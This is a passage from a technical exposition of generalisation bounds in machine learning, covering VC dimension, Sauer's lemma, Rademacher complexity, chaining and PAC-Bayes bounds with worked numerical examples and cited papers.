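and the best λ, √(2 ln N/v), gives the lemma. This is the Cramér-Chernoff argument for an expectation instead of a tail. The margin for a tail was the smallest value of (ψ(λ) + ln(1/δ))/λ, and here ln N takes the place of ln(1/δ). Jensen's inequality replaces Markov's, and the sum over j does the work of the union bound.

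Now fix the sample, so that only the signs are random. We may subtract 1/2 from every loss without changing R̂, for the same reason as before. Each term sᵢ(ℓ(h, zᵢ) − 1/2)/n then lies in an interval of length at most 1/n, so by Hoeffding's lemma the sum of n terms has variance proxy 1/(4n). If the predictors in H produce at most N different lists of losses on the sample, then

R̂ ≤ √(ln N/(2n)).

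For a finite class, this bound is worse than the union bound. With a million predictors, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, 2R is at most 5.3 percentage points and the full margin is 6.5, compared with 2.9 from the union bound. The advantage is that N counts the distinct lists of losses on the sample, which can be few even when H is infinite.

### Growth function and VC dimension

For the rest of this section, the loss is the zero-one loss and there are two possible answers. The growth function Π(n) is the largest number of different patterns of answers that H can produce on n inputs, which is at most 2ⁿ. H shatters a set of n inputs if it produces all 2ⁿ patterns on that set. The VC dimension d, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that H shatters. H need not shatter every set of size d.

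Half-planes, which label the points on one side of a line "yes", have VC dimension 3. They shatter any three points that don't lie on a line, but no set of four. If one of the four points lies inside the triangle formed by the others, every half-plane containing those three also contains the fourth. Otherwise the points are the corners of a quadrilateral, and no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other. In k dimensions, half-spaces have VC dimension k + 1.

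The VC dimension is often close to the number of parameters, but it need not be. The rule "yes if sin(θx) ≥ 0" has a single parameter θ and infinite VC dimension, because a large θ makes the sine oscillate fast enough to produce any pattern on suitably chosen points.

Below the VC dimension, the growth function is 2ⁿ. Above it, Sauer's lemma shows that it grows only like a polynomial:

Π(n) ≤ C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d) ≤ (en/d)^d for n ≥ d,

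where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of n points. Garivier, in *PAC learning, No-Free-Lunch theorem, uniform convergence, advanced Chernoff*, proves a stronger claim by induction on n: any collection of patterns shatters at least as many sets of points as it has patterns, counting the empty set. Set one point aside. Let A be the collection of patterns that appear on the other points, and B the collection of those that appear with both answers on the point set aside. The original collection has |A| + |B| patterns. By induction, A shatters at least |A| sets and B at least |B|. The original collection shatters every set that A shatters, and also every set that B shatters with the extra point added. No set is counted twice, since only the second kind contains the extra point. No shattered set has more than d points, which gives the first inequality in Sauer's lemma.

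Garivier derives the second inequality from a Chernoff bound. The sum of the C(n, i) is 2ⁿ times the probability of at most d heads in n tosses of a fair coin. For n ≥ 2d it is therefore at most

2ⁿe^(−n·kl(d/n‖1/2)) = (n/d)^d (1 + d/(n − d))^(n−d) ≤ (en/d)^d.

(For n between d and 2d, (en/d)^d is at least 2ⁿ, so there is nothing to prove.)

Putting N = (en/d)^d into Massart's bound shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

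L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + √(2d ln(en/d)/n) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

The margin is of order √(d ln(n/d)/n) when n is much larger than d.

### Intervals on a line

Suppose each input is a number and each predictor answers "yes" inside some interval and "no" outside it. There are uncountably many intervals, but their VC dimension d is 2. They shatter any two different points but no three, because an interval that contains the outer two also contains the middle one.

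An interval contains either none of n different inputs or a run of neighbouring ones, so Π(n) = 1 + n(n + 1)/2, which equals the sum in Sauer's lemma. For 10,000 inputs this is about 50 million patterns out of a possible 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. The bound on 2R is √(2 ln(50,005,001)/10,000), or 6.0 percentage points, and McDiarmid's term adds 1.2 points at δ = 0.05.

In this case we can also find R almost exactly. R is the expected value of the largest sum of signs over a run of neighbouring points, divided by n. For large n and distinct inputs, this is about √(π/2)/√n, or 1.25/√n. With 10,000 coin-flip labels, the best interval gets about 48.75% of them wrong, so R is about 1.25 percentage points and 2R is about 2.5. Repeated inputs can only lower R.

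Vapnik and Chervonenkis originally symmetrised the probability instead of the mean. They bounded P(U ≥ ε) by twice the probability that L̂′(h) − L̂(h) reaches ε/2 for some h, then took a union bound over the patterns on the two samples together. In Seldin's version, the margin is √(8 ln(2Π(2n)/δ)/n).

| Bound for intervals, 10,000 examples, δ = 0.05 | Margin |
|---|---|
| Vapnik and Chervonenkis's argument | 13.5 points |
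| Massart's and Sauer's lemmas | 7.2 points |
| R̂ measured on the sample | 6.2 points |
| R calculated directly | 3.7 points |
| One interval, fixed in advance | 1.2 points |

### Many features, small weights

Half-spaces with 100 features have VC dimension d = 101. With 10,000 examples, the bound on the gap between true and training error is 35 percentage points. Reducing it to five points takes about 860,000 examples.

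Rademacher complexity can avoid this problem because it also applies to real-valued scores. Let the score of an input x be the inner product ⟨w, x⟩, where the weight vector w has length at most W and every input has length at most B. The largest value of (1/n)⟨w, Σ sᵢxᵢ⟩ over all such w is W/n times the length of Σ sᵢxᵢ. The mean squared length of this sum is at most nB², because the cross terms average to zero. The complexity of the scores is therefore at most WB/√n, regardless of the number of features.

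By the contraction principle, which Hajek and Raginsky prove, if the loss changes at most M times as fast as the score, the complexity of the losses is at most M times that of the scores. Suppose W = B = 1 and the loss falls linearly from 1 to 0 as the score moves from zero to 0.1 on the correct side. Then M = 10, and for 10,000 examples 2R is at most 20 percentage points, however many features there are. This loss is never below the zero-one loss, so the result also bounds the error rate. The drawback is that correct answers with scores close to zero now count partly as errors.

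### Removing the logarithm

The bound from Sauer's lemma contains a logarithm that the direct calculation for intervals does not. The logarithm comes from Massart's lemma, which doesn't use the fact that most of the 50 million patterns differ from some other pattern at only a few points.

Chaining, a technique due to Dudley, takes this similarity into account. Choose a few patterns such that every pattern in the class is roughly close to one of them, then a larger set that comes twice as close, and so on. Each pattern is then the end of a chain of steps, from a coarse approximation to finer and finer ones. There are many possible fine steps, but each changes the sum very little, so its variance proxy is small. Applying Massart's lemma to each level separately and adding up the levels gives Dudley's entropy integral,

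R̂ ≤ (constant/√n) × ∫ √(ln N(u)) du,

where N(u) is the number of patterns needed to come within distance u of all the others. By a result of Haussler, N(u) is at most of order u to a negative power proportional to d, with no dependence on n. The integral is then at most a constant times √d, and R̂ is at most a constant times √(d/n).

The improvement is mostly theoretical, because the constant is large. A common version has a constant of 12, which for intervals with 10,000 examples gives a bound on 2R roughly four times the 6.0 points from Sauer's lemma.

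*Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) uses the proof checker Lean 4 to verify symmetrisation, McDiarmid's inequality, the resulting Rademacher bound, Massart's lemma and Dudley's integral. The bound covers countable classes, and also classes that vary continuously with a parameter, provided a countable set of parameter values can approximate all the others. Some such condition is necessary because the maximum over an uncountable class may have no well-defined probability distribution. *Null Measurability at the Symmetrization Interface in VC Learning* (Gupta, 2026) shows that Vapnik and Chervonenkis's argument needs only a weaker condition than recent work had assumed.

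### No better rate for every distribution

A simple example shows that √(d/n) is the best possible rate. Take d points that H shatters, make them equally likely as inputs, and let the labels be coin flips. Every predictor then has a risk of 1/2. But H contains a predictor that gives, at each point, whichever label is more common there in the sample. If a point appears k times, the more common label exceeds k/2 by about √(k/(2π)) on average. With about n/d examples at each of the d points, the training error of this predictor is below 1/2 by about

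√(d/(2πn)) ≈ 0.4√(d/n).

Any bound on the largest gap that holds for every distribution must hold for this one, so it can improve on the chaining bound by at most a constant factor.

One might object that the gap does no harm here, since no predictor in the class is better than any other. Hajek and Raginsky prove a lower bound that meets this objection. They give each of d − 1 shattered points a hidden correct answer, which the label matches with probability slightly above 1/2. An algorithm has to work out the correct answers from about n/(d − 1) noisy labels per point, and if the noise is strong enough it often guesses wrong. Let the noise rate be at most s, as in the section on finite classes, and let C = 1/(1 − 2s). For d ≥ 2 and n ≥ d − 1, every algorithm has an expected excess risk, for some distribution of this kind, of at least

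(1/16) × the smaller of √((d − 1)/n) and C(d − 1)/n.

The slow rate is unavoidable when the labels can be almost pure noise, and even with limited noise the excess risk cannot shrink faster than 1/n.

If d is infinite, uniform convergence fails. For every n, H shatters some set of 2n points. If these points are equally likely as inputs and one predictor in H is always right, H also contains a predictor that is right on every point in the sample and wrong on all the others. Its training error is zero, and its risk is at least 1/2. Garivier shows that no algorithm can learn such a class. For every algorithm and sample size, there is a distribution under which some predictor in H makes no errors, but the algorithm's predictor has a risk of at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. With the zero-one loss, a class is therefore learnable for every distribution exactly when its VC dimension is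 finite. When it is finite, the sample size needed to bring every gap below ε is between two constant multiples of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε².

### Local Rademacher complexity

Better rates are possible under assumptions about the distribution, such as the Bernstein condition. Local Rademacher complexity, which is the complexity of only those members of the class whose expected squared loss is at most r, extends these rates from finite to infinite classes. For the zero-one loss and VC dimension d, Bousquet and colleagues bound it by a constant times √(rd ln n/n), which shrinks with r. The argument for better rates uses the local complexity of the excess losses ℓ(h, z) − ℓ(h*, z), where h* is the best predictor in the class. By the Bernstein condition, a bound on the excess risk of the chosen predictor also bounds its expected squared excess loss. The predictor therefore lies in a smaller part of the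 class, whose lower complexity gives a better bound on the excess risk. Repeating this step improves the bound until r is of order d ln n/n, where the local complexity equals r. The bound on the excess risk is then also of this order, instead of √(d/n). The argument uses Talagrand's inequality instead of McDiarmid's because McDiarmid's margin of order 1/√n would not shrink with the variance.

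## PAC-Bayes bounds

The union bound cannot give every predictor in an uncountable class a positive share of δ. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid this by averaging over predictors instead of adding up their failure probabilities. David McAllester proved the first PAC-Bayes bounds in the late 1990s. Van Erven explains them as a combination of the Cramér-Chernoff method and a continuous version of the union bound.

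The guarantee applies to a randomised predictor. After seeing the sample, the learner picks a distribution Q over the class H, called the posterior, and draws a new predictor from Q for each prediction. The risk L(Q) of the randomised predictor is the average of L(h) over Q, and its empirical risk L̂(Q) is the average of L̂(h) over Q. The learner must also fix a distribution P over H, called the prior, before seeing the sample. P has the same role as the weights π(h) in the Occam bound.

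### The proof

Fix a predictor h and a number λ > 0. For a loss between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's lemma bounds the moment generating function of the gap:

E[e^(λn(L(h) − L̂(h)))] ≤ e^(nλ²/8).

Let f(h) = λn(L(h) − L̂(h)) − nλ²/8. Here f(h) depends on the sample through L̂(h), and by the lemma, E[e^(f(h))] ≤ 1 for every h.

Now average over the prior. P does not depend on the sample, so we may swap the two expectations:

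E[E_P[e^(f(h))]] = E_P[E[e^(f(h))]] ≤ 1.

The inner average on the left, E_P[e^(f(h))], is a single random number. By Markov's inequality, it is at most 1/δ with probability at least 1 − δ, and this is the only probabilistic step in the argument.

It remains to get from P to Q. An average under P becomes an average under Q if we multiply each term by the ratio dP/dQ. Hence, for any Q with a finite KL divergence from P,

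E_P[e^(f(h))] ≥ E_Q[e^(f(h) − ln(dQ/dP)(h))] ≥ e^(E_Q[f(h)] − KL(Q‖P)).

(The first step is an inequality only because P may give weight to predictors that Q rules out. The second is Jensen's inequality.) Taking logarithms and using the bound of 1/δ gives

E_Q[f(h)] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ).

Finally, put in the definition of f and divide by λn. With probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior Q satisfies

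L(Q) ≤ L̂(Q) + λ/8 + (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/(λn).

The bound holds for all Q at once because the Markov step doesn't involve Q. The learner may therefore choose Q in any way, including by minimising the right side.

If Q puts all its weight on one predictor ĥ, then KL(Q‖P) = ln(1/P(ĥ)), and the bound reduces to the Occam bound. If the learner ignores the sample and keeps Q = P, the divergence is zero, and the penalty is the same as for a single fixed predictor.

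The margin is smallest at λ = √(8(KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/n), where it equals √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)). This λ depends on Q, and so usually on the sample, but the proof requires λ to be fixed before the sample is seen. The next section deals with this problem in general.

### The Donsker-Varadhan formula

The step from P to Q is the change-of-measure inequality:

E_Q[f] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln E_P[e^f].

It cannot be improved in general. Let Q* be the distribution that multiplies each predictor's prior weight by e^(f(h)) and rescales the total to 1. This is the exponential tilting from the proof of Cramér's theorem, now applied to predictors. Writing out the logarithms shows that

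E_Q[f] − KL(Q‖P) = ln E_P[e^f] − KL(Q‖Q*).

A KL divergence is never negative, so the left side is largest when Q = Q*, and

ln E_P[e^f] = max over Q of (E_Q[f] − KL(Q‖P)).

This is the Donsker-Varadhan formula. The change of measure holds with equality when Q = Q*, so improving on it requires a different measure of the distance between P and Q. One reason to try is that algorithms are known to generalise well in some cases where the KL divergence is large enough to make the bound vacuous, as Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024) point out in *More PAC-Bayes bounds*.

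In *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds*, Liu, Fan and Gündüz (2026) study the simpler problem of bounding an event's probability under one distribution, given its probability under another. They keep track only of whether the event happened, which reduces each distribution to a coin flip. This never increases a divergence, so the divergence between the two coin flips is at most that between the original distributions. The method improves on the best earlier inequalities for several divergences, such as the squared Hellinger distance, but only reproduces the known result for the KL divergence.

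### Why spreading the weight helps

The union bound adds a separate failure probability for each predictor, even when many predictors are nearly identical. For a million evenly spaced thresholds and 10,000 examples, it gave a margin of 2.9 percentage points.

Let P instead be uniform over all thresholds between 0 and 1, and let Q be uniform over an interval of width 0.01 that the learner places after seeing the sample. Then KL(Q‖P) = ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats, wherever the interval lies. The width is fixed in advance, so the best λ is too, and with δ = 0.05 the margin is √((4.6 + 3.0)/20,000), or 1.9 points. This bound covers uncountably many thresholds, but the predictions become slightly noisy. If the inputs are spread evenly, a random threshold from the interval disagrees with the middle one on 0.25% of inputs on average.

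For a countable class, Seldin splits the divergence into two parts:

KL(Q‖P) = E_Q[ln(1/P(h))] − H(Q),

where H(Q) = E_Q[ln(1/Q(h))] is the entropy of Q. The first part is the average Occam penalty, and the second is a discount for not choosing. Suppose that 1,000 out of a million equally weighted predictors tie for the lowest training error. Picking one of them costs ln 1,000,000 ≈ 13.8 nats. Spreading Q evenly over all of them leaves L̂(Q) unchanged and costs only 6.9.

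### The kl form and McAllester's bound

The proof uses Hoeffding's lemma only to show that E[e^(f(h))] ≤ 1. Any other bound on the moment generating function for one predictor can replace it, and the resulting PAC-Bayes bound has the same strengths and weaknesses as the inequality which that replacement gives for one predictor.

The kl inequality was the best choice for zero-one losses, so let f(h) = n·kl(L̂(h)‖L(h)). The binary kl is the Cramér transform of a coin flip, which means that it already contains a maximum over λ. In effect, f now uses the best λ for each predictor and each sample. For a fixed λ the exponential has a mean of at most 1, but the largest of these exponentials has a bigger mean. Maurer's lemma (2004) limits it:

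E[e^(n·kl(L̂(h)‖L(h)))] ≤ 2√n.

For a zero-one loss with risk p, the number of errors is k with probability C(n, k)pᵏ(1 − p)^(n−k), and

e^(n·kl(k/n‖p)) = (k/n)ᵏ(1 − k/n)^(n−k)/(pᵏ(1 − p)^(n−k)).

When we multiply the two, the unknown p cancels, and the mean is the sum over k of

C(n, k)(k/n)ᵏ(1 − k/n)^(n−k).

Each term is the probability of exactly k heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability k/n. No term exceeds 1, so the sum is at most n + 1. Most terms are much smaller than 1, however. By Stirling's formula, each is about √(n/(2πk(n − k))) when k is not close to 0 or n, and the whole sum is about 1.25√n. For other losses between 0 and 1, Maurer shows that replacing each loss with a coin flip of the same mean never decreases the expectation.

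The rest of the proof goes through with 2√n in place of 1. Since kl is convex in its two arguments together, Jensen's inequality moves the average over Q inside it, and with probability at least 1 − δ every Q satisfies

kl(L̂(Q)‖L(Q)) ≤ K, where K = (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ))/n.

This is the PAC-Bayes-kl bound, due to Langford and Seeger (2001) and Seeger (2002), with Maurer's constant. As with a single predictor, a binary search turns it into an upper limit on L(Q). Pinsker's inequality gives the looser but simpler square-root form, which usually carries McAllester's name:

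L(Q) ≤ L̂(Q) + √(K/2).

Neither form requires the learner to choose λ.

The refined Pinsker inequality gives L̂(Q) + √(2L̂(Q)K) + 2K. García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, halve the last term:

L(Q) ≤ L̂(Q) + √(2L̂(Q)K) + K.

They call this the refined Tolstikhin-Seldin bound, after the two researchers who published the version with 2K. It is the tightest of the closed formulas they compared when L̂(Q) and K are both small. For larger K, the square-root form is usually tighter. When L̂(Q) is large and K is small, another of their new bounds is the tightest, which adds a factor of 1 − L̂(Q) to the refined Pinsker inequality. A closed formula has the advantage of being easy to minimise by gradient descent. They also show how to compute the gradient of the kl bound itself, which removes much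 of the need for the approximations.

### Catoni's bound and Bernstein versions

Catoni (2007) keeps λ fixed, but uses the coin's moment generating function where the first proof used Hoeffding's quadratic. For a loss X between 0 and 1 with mean L(h), E[e^(−λX)] ≤ 1 − L(h)(1 − e^(−λ)). The same steps then give

L(Q) ≤ [1 − exp(−λL̂(Q) − (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/n)]/(1 − e^(−λ)).

Catoni's bound has no ln(2√n) term because its derivation doesn't take a maximum over λ. With the best λ, its right side equals the kl bound without that term. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues show that Catoni's bound holds for all λ at once if the term is added back. Adding ln(2√n) is therefore one way to allow λ to be chosen after seeing the sample.

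For a Bernstein version, use e^(−u) ≤ 1 − u + u²/2, which holds for u ≥ 0. If s(h) is the expected squared loss of h, van Erven's argument gives

L(Q) ≤ L̂(Q) + (λ/2)E_Q[s(h)] + (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/(λn).

Compared with the Hoeffding version, λ/8 has become λ/2 times the average squared loss, which is an improvement if that average is below 1/4. It is usually unknown, but for losses between 0 and 1 it is at most L(Q). Moving this term to the left side gives, for λ below 2,

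L(Q) ≤ [L̂(Q) + (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/(λn)]/(1 − λ/2).

Seldin derives the same formula from the kl bound, with ln(2√n/δ) in place of ln(1/δ). This version, called the PAC-Bayes-λ inequality, holds simultaneously for all λ between 0 and 2.

The argument also works for the excess loss D = ℓ(h, z) − ℓ(h*, z), where h* is the best predictor in the class. D may be as low as −1, which for λ up to 1 raises the coefficient 1/2 to e − 2 ≈ 0.72. Under the Bernstein condition E[D²] ≤ C · E[D] with C ≥ 1, the choice λ = 1/(2C) gives

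L(Q) − L(h*) ≤ 1.56(L̂(Q) − L̂(h*)) + 3.12C(KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/n,

up to rounding of the two constants. If Q does no worse on the sample than h*, only the last term matters. So the fast rate that the Bernstein condition gave for finite classes carries over to infinite ones, with KL(Q‖P) in place of ln|H|.

### An example with 60,000 examples

Suppose a randomised neural network has a training error of 3% on 60,000 examples, KL(Q‖P) is 5,000 nats, and δ = 0.05. A divergence of this size is easy to reach. A common choice is to make Q a normal distribution centred on the trained weights, with independent coordinates of standard deviation σ, and P the same distribution centred on the initial weights. Then KL(Q‖P) is the squared distance between the two weight vectors divided by 2σ², so it equals 5,000 when training has moved the weights a distance of 100σ.

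Since ln(2√60,000/0.05) ≈ 9.19, we have K = 5,009.19/60,000 ≈ 0.0835. The square-root form gives a bound of 0.03 + √(0.0835/2) ≈ 0.234, or 23.4%. The kl form gives 15.4%, because kl(0.03‖0.153) ≈ 0.0827 is below K and kl(0.03‖0.154) ≈ 0.0836 is just above it.

The table adds the other bounds, and a second case in which the divergence is only 500 nats.

| Bound on L(Q) | Inequality for one predictor | KL = 5,000 | KL = 500 |
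|---|---|---|---|
| Square-root form (McAllester) | Hoeffding | 23.4% | 9.5% |
| PAC-Bayes-λ, best λ | Bernstein, with the risk as variance | 22.3% | 6.3% |
| Refined Tolstikhin-Seldin | kl, simplified | 18.4% | 6.1% |
| Catoni, λ = 2 | coin flip, at one fixed λ | 15.4% | 7.6% |
| PAC-Bayes-kl | kl | 15.4% | 5.8% |

Catoni's bound with λ = 2 almost matches the kl bound in the first case, where the best λ is about 1.8. In the second case the best λ is about 0.7, and using λ = 2 instead loosens the bound by nearly two points. The Bernstein version barely improves on Hoeffding's when the divergence is large, because the deviation is then far beyond the range where the variance matters most.

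The divergence accounts for nearly all of the margin. Even if the network made no training errors, the kl bound would be 8.0%. More noise lowers the divergence. Doubling σ would reduce it from 5,000 to 1,250 if the weights moved the same distance. But more noise usually also raises the training error, so the bound is good only for networks that still work with perturbed weights.

### The Gibbs posterior

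For a fixed λ, which Q makes the bound smallest? In the Hoeffding version only two terms depend on Q, so we need to minimise λnL̂(Q) + KL(Q‖P). The Donsker-Varadhan formula with f(h) = −λnL̂(h) gives the answer:

Q(h) = P(h)e^(−λnL̂(h))/E_P[e^(−λnL̂)].

This is the Gibbs posterior. Under the zero-one loss, nL̂(h) is the number of training errors, so each additional error multiplies a predictor's weight by e^(−λ). If two predictors have equal prior weight and one makes ten more errors, then with λ = 0.5 it gets 0.7% of the other's posterior weight. As λ grows, the posterior concentrates on the predictors with the fewest errors, and as λ falls to zero, it approaches the prior.

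The same Gibbs distribution minimises Catoni's bound and, for a fixed λ, the PAC-Bayes-λ bound. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues find that the optimal posterior for the kl bound is also a Gibbs distribution, with a λ that depends on the data. The formula for the Gibbs distribution resembles Bayes' rule, and the two agree if the loss is the negative log-likelihood and λ = 1. With the zero-one loss they generally differ, and Seldin notes that the Bayesian posterior then typically does not minimise the bound.

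Since the PAC-Bayes-λ inequality holds for every λ at once, a learner can alternate between computing the Gibbs posterior for the current λ and finding the best λ for that posterior. No step raises the bound, but the process may stop at a local minimum.

The denominator is an average over the whole class, which is usually impossible to compute when the class is infinite. Restricting Q to normal distributions, as in the example above, avoids this computation but can make the bound non-convex. Seldin describes an alternative method that trains m predictors, each on a small subset of r examples, and tests each on the n − r examples it has not seen. The class then has only m members, so the Gibbs posterior is a simple weighted list, and the bound holds with n − r in place of n.

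### Priors learned from part of the data

KL(Q‖P) is small when the prior P is close to the posterior Q that training produces. For a given learning rule, the prior with the lowest expected divergence is the posterior averaged over the random draw of the sample, as van Erven notes. Computing this average requires knowing the data distribution, but the theorem allows the prior to depend on that distribution as long as it does not depend on the sample. Catoni used this freedom in theoretical work with "localised" priors, which are Gibbs distributions with the true risk in place of the empirical risk.

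In practice, people learn the prior from part of the data. For example, they might use the first 30,000 of the 60,000 examples to choose P and compute the bound on the other 30,000, which P does not depend on. Q may depend on all 60,000. Suppose this reduces the divergence from 5,000 nats to 50, while the error on the second half is still 3%. Then K ≈ 0.0020, and the kl bound falls from 15.4% to 4.2%, even though it uses half as many examples.

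García-Pérez and colleagues object that on harder tasks this amounts to a train-test split. They point to earlier results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, where the posterior barely moved away from a prior learned in this way and performed no better. In that case, one could keep the prior's predictor and use the second half of the data as a test set. For a predictor with 3% errors on 30,000 fresh examples, the ordinary kl inequality gives an upper bound of 3.2% on the true error rate. The PAC-Bayes bound is better only if training on the second half reduces the error by more than the bound's extra terms add.

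Splitting the data is also wasteful, since the bound counts only the examples that the prior has not used. Recursive PAC-Bayes, which Seldin presents in detail, recovers some of the loss. Let Q₁ be the distribution learned from the first part, Q₂ the final posterior, and γ a number between 0 and 1 chosen before looking at the second part. Then

L(Q₂) = [L(Q₂) − γL(Q₁)] + γL(Q₁).

One can bound the last term, which involves Q₁, with all 60,000 examples because the prior for Q₁ used no data. The divergence of Q₁ from that prior is large, but γ scales the whole term down. Bounding the bracket requires the second part of the data, with Q₁ as the prior. The difference in the bracket has a small variance if both distributions mostly err on the same examples, so the method bounds it with the split-kl inequality. One can also divide the data into more parts and apply the decomposition again to L(Q₁).

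### From a randomised predictor to a fixed one

The bound applies to a classifier that draws new weights for every input, but people rarely deploy one. There are several ways to replace this random predictor with a fixed one.

One option is to let the predictors vote, with weights given by Q. The vote is wrong only if predictors with at least half the weight are wrong. The expected weight of the wrong predictors is L(Q), so by Markov's inequality the vote's risk is at most 2L(Q). In the example with 5,000 nats this gives 30.8%. This bound is loose because different predictors make different mistakes, so voting usually helps. Applying Markov's inequality to the square of the wrong weight accounts for this, and bounds the vote's risk by four times the probability that two independent draws from Q err on the same example. Seldin gives the example of M ≥ 3 classifiers that each err on a different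 1/M of the inputs. Their equal-weight vote never errs, while the first bound is 2/M and the second is 4/M².

But drawing two predictors from Q doubles the divergence. If the doubled divergence is 10,000 nats and there are 60,000 training examples, the second bound is at least 61%, even if no two predictors made an error on the same training example. The second bound is useful mainly when KL(Q‖P)/n is small.

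Another approach is to draw one predictor from Q and keep it. The proof needs only a small change. Before the use of Jensen's inequality, we had

E[E_Q[e^(f(h) − ln(dQ/dP)(h))]] ≤ 1,

and Markov's inequality applies directly to the random choice of sample and predictor together. With probability at least 1 − δ over both,

f(h) ≤ ln(dQ/dP)(h) + ln(1/δ).

Researchers call this disintegration. It requires fixing in advance the rule that determines Q from the sample. The bound then uses the log-ratio for the drawn predictor instead of its average, the KL divergence. For the normal distributions in the example, this log-ratio has a mean of 5,000 and a standard deviation of √(2 × 5,000) = 100. If the drawn predictor's training error is still 3%, a log-ratio two standard deviations above the mean raises the kl bound only from 15.4% to 15.7%.

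Disintegrated bounds hold for a random draw from Q, but most people would rather use the trained weights w̄ at its centre. If the loss is convex in the weights, Jensen's inequality gives L(w̄) ≤ L(Q), so a bound on L(Q) also applies to w̄. The loss of a neural network is not convex in its weights, and earlier work on networks often relied on margins instead. If the noise moves every output by less than a quarter of some margin γ, then the noisy network has a margin of at most γ/2 on any example that w̄ misclassifies. A bound for the noisy network that counts margins of at most γ/2 as errors therefore also bounds the error of w̄.

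Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds*, start from an identity that needs no margin:

L(w̄) − L̂(w̄) = [L(Q) − L̂(Q)] + [(L(w̄) − L(Q)) − (L̂(w̄) − L̂(Q))].

A PAC-Bayes bound controls the first bracket. The second is the exact change in the generalisation gap when Q is replaced by its centre. It equals the difference between the noise's effect on the loss on fresh data and its effect on the loss on the sample, so it is small when the two effects are similar, even if both are large. It can be bounded for all centres within a fixed distance of the origin, using the Rademacher complexity of the difference between the loss at the centre and the average loss under noise.

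For normal noise, the resulting terms grow with σ and with two measures of how sharply the network's outputs respond to changes in the weights, and they shrink like 1/√n. Reducing σ makes these terms smaller but the KL divergence larger, so σ has to balance the two. An earlier margin-based method left a remainder that did not shrink with n. The newer method requires a smooth loss, which rules out the zero-one loss. It can still bound an error rate by using a smooth loss that is never below the zero-one loss, but the bound then includes the difference between the two losses.

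### Is the ln(2√n) necessary?

If Q = P, the learner has made no selection from the data, and the ordinary kl inequality applies with ln(1/δ). The PAC-Bayes-kl bound has ln(2√n/δ) instead. In 2002, John Langford asked whether the extra term could be removed.

The ln(2√n) term hardly matters in large samples. In the case with 60,000 examples and 5,000 nats, dropping it lowers the bound from 15.39% to 15.38%. But with 30 examples, a training error of 2%, a divergence of 1 nat and δ = 0.1, dropping it would lower the bound from 23% to 16%.

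No refinement of Maurer's lemma can remove the term, because the expectation in the lemma is at least √n for zero-one losses with risk strictly between 0 and 1. The kl inequality for a single predictor avoids the term by bounding the tail probability directly, but PAC-Bayes proofs must use the expectation of an exponential so that they can average over P.

The proof also works with any other convex function of L̂(Q) and L(Q) in place of kl, provided one replaces 2√n with the largest possible mean of the corresponding exponential. Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021), in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, prove that no such function gives a smaller bound on any sample than the kl bound with ln(1/δ). Catoni's bound reaches this limit for a given sample with the best λ, but the best λ changes from sample to sample. They left open whether a single function, fixed in advance,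 can reach the limit on average over samples. When they trained a small neural network to represent the convex function, the resulting bound seemed to come close to the limit in some cases.

Guan, Farokhi and Zhu (2025), in *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds*, remove the term for a single chosen predictor from a finite class. They bound the probability of failure under the learner's choice by its probability under the prior, using Rényi divergences, a family that includes the KL divergence as a limiting case. In the best case their bound is

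kl(L̂(h)‖L(h)) ≤ (ln(1/P_min) + ln(1/δ))/n,

where P_min is the smallest prior weight of any predictor. In a test with 50 linear classifiers and between 100 and 1,600 examples, it was tighter than the PAC-Bayes-kl bound throughout. But with a uniform prior it is the Occam bound, which the union bound gives in one line, and with any other prior it charges every predictor as much as the least likely one. It does not help with posteriors that spread their weight, which are the reason for using PAC-Bayes in the first place.

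Even without the logarithm, PAC-Bayes bounds would not match the best test-set bound for zero-one losses, which uses exact binomial probabilities. Foong and colleagues measured the difference on artificial classification tasks with one-dimensional inputs and 30 to 60 examples. They trained the learning algorithm, the prior and the form of the bound together to make the final guarantee as tight as possible. This setting should favour PAC-Bayes, since with so few examples, holding some out for testing leaves much less data for training. The PAC-Bayes bounds were about as tight as the kl inequality applied to a held-out test set, but the exact binomial test-set bound was tighter.

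## Unbounded losses, dependent data and the choice of λ

The first PAC-Bayes bound in the previous section requires a λ fixed in advance, losses between 0 and 1, and independent examples. All three requirements can be relaxed. The range of the loss enters the proof only through a bound on its moment generating function. Suppose that, for every h in H,

ln E[e^(λ(L(h) − ℓ(h, z)))] ≤ ψ(λ).

Then for a fixed λ, with probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior Q satisfies

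L(Q) ≤ L̂(Q) + ψ(λ)/λ + (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/(λn).

For losses between 0 and 1, ψ(λ) = λ²/8 gives the earlier bound.

### A grid of values for λ

Unlike the best λ for a single predictor, the best λ in a PAC-Bayes bound depends on KL(Q‖P), which the learner knows only after training. For each fixed λ, the bound fails on a set of samples with probability at most δ. This set can differ from one λ to another, so choosing λ after training is safe only if the sample avoids all of these sets. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues list two papers, from 2020 and 2021, that optimised λ without allowing for this.

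Choosing λ from a poor guess of the divergence can make the bound much looser. Suppose we have 60,000 examples, losses between 0 and 1, and δ = 0.05. If we expect a divergence of 5,000 nats, the best λ is 0.82. If training then produces a divergence of only 500 nats, this λ gives a margin of 11.2 percentage points, while the best λ for 500 nats would have given 6.5.

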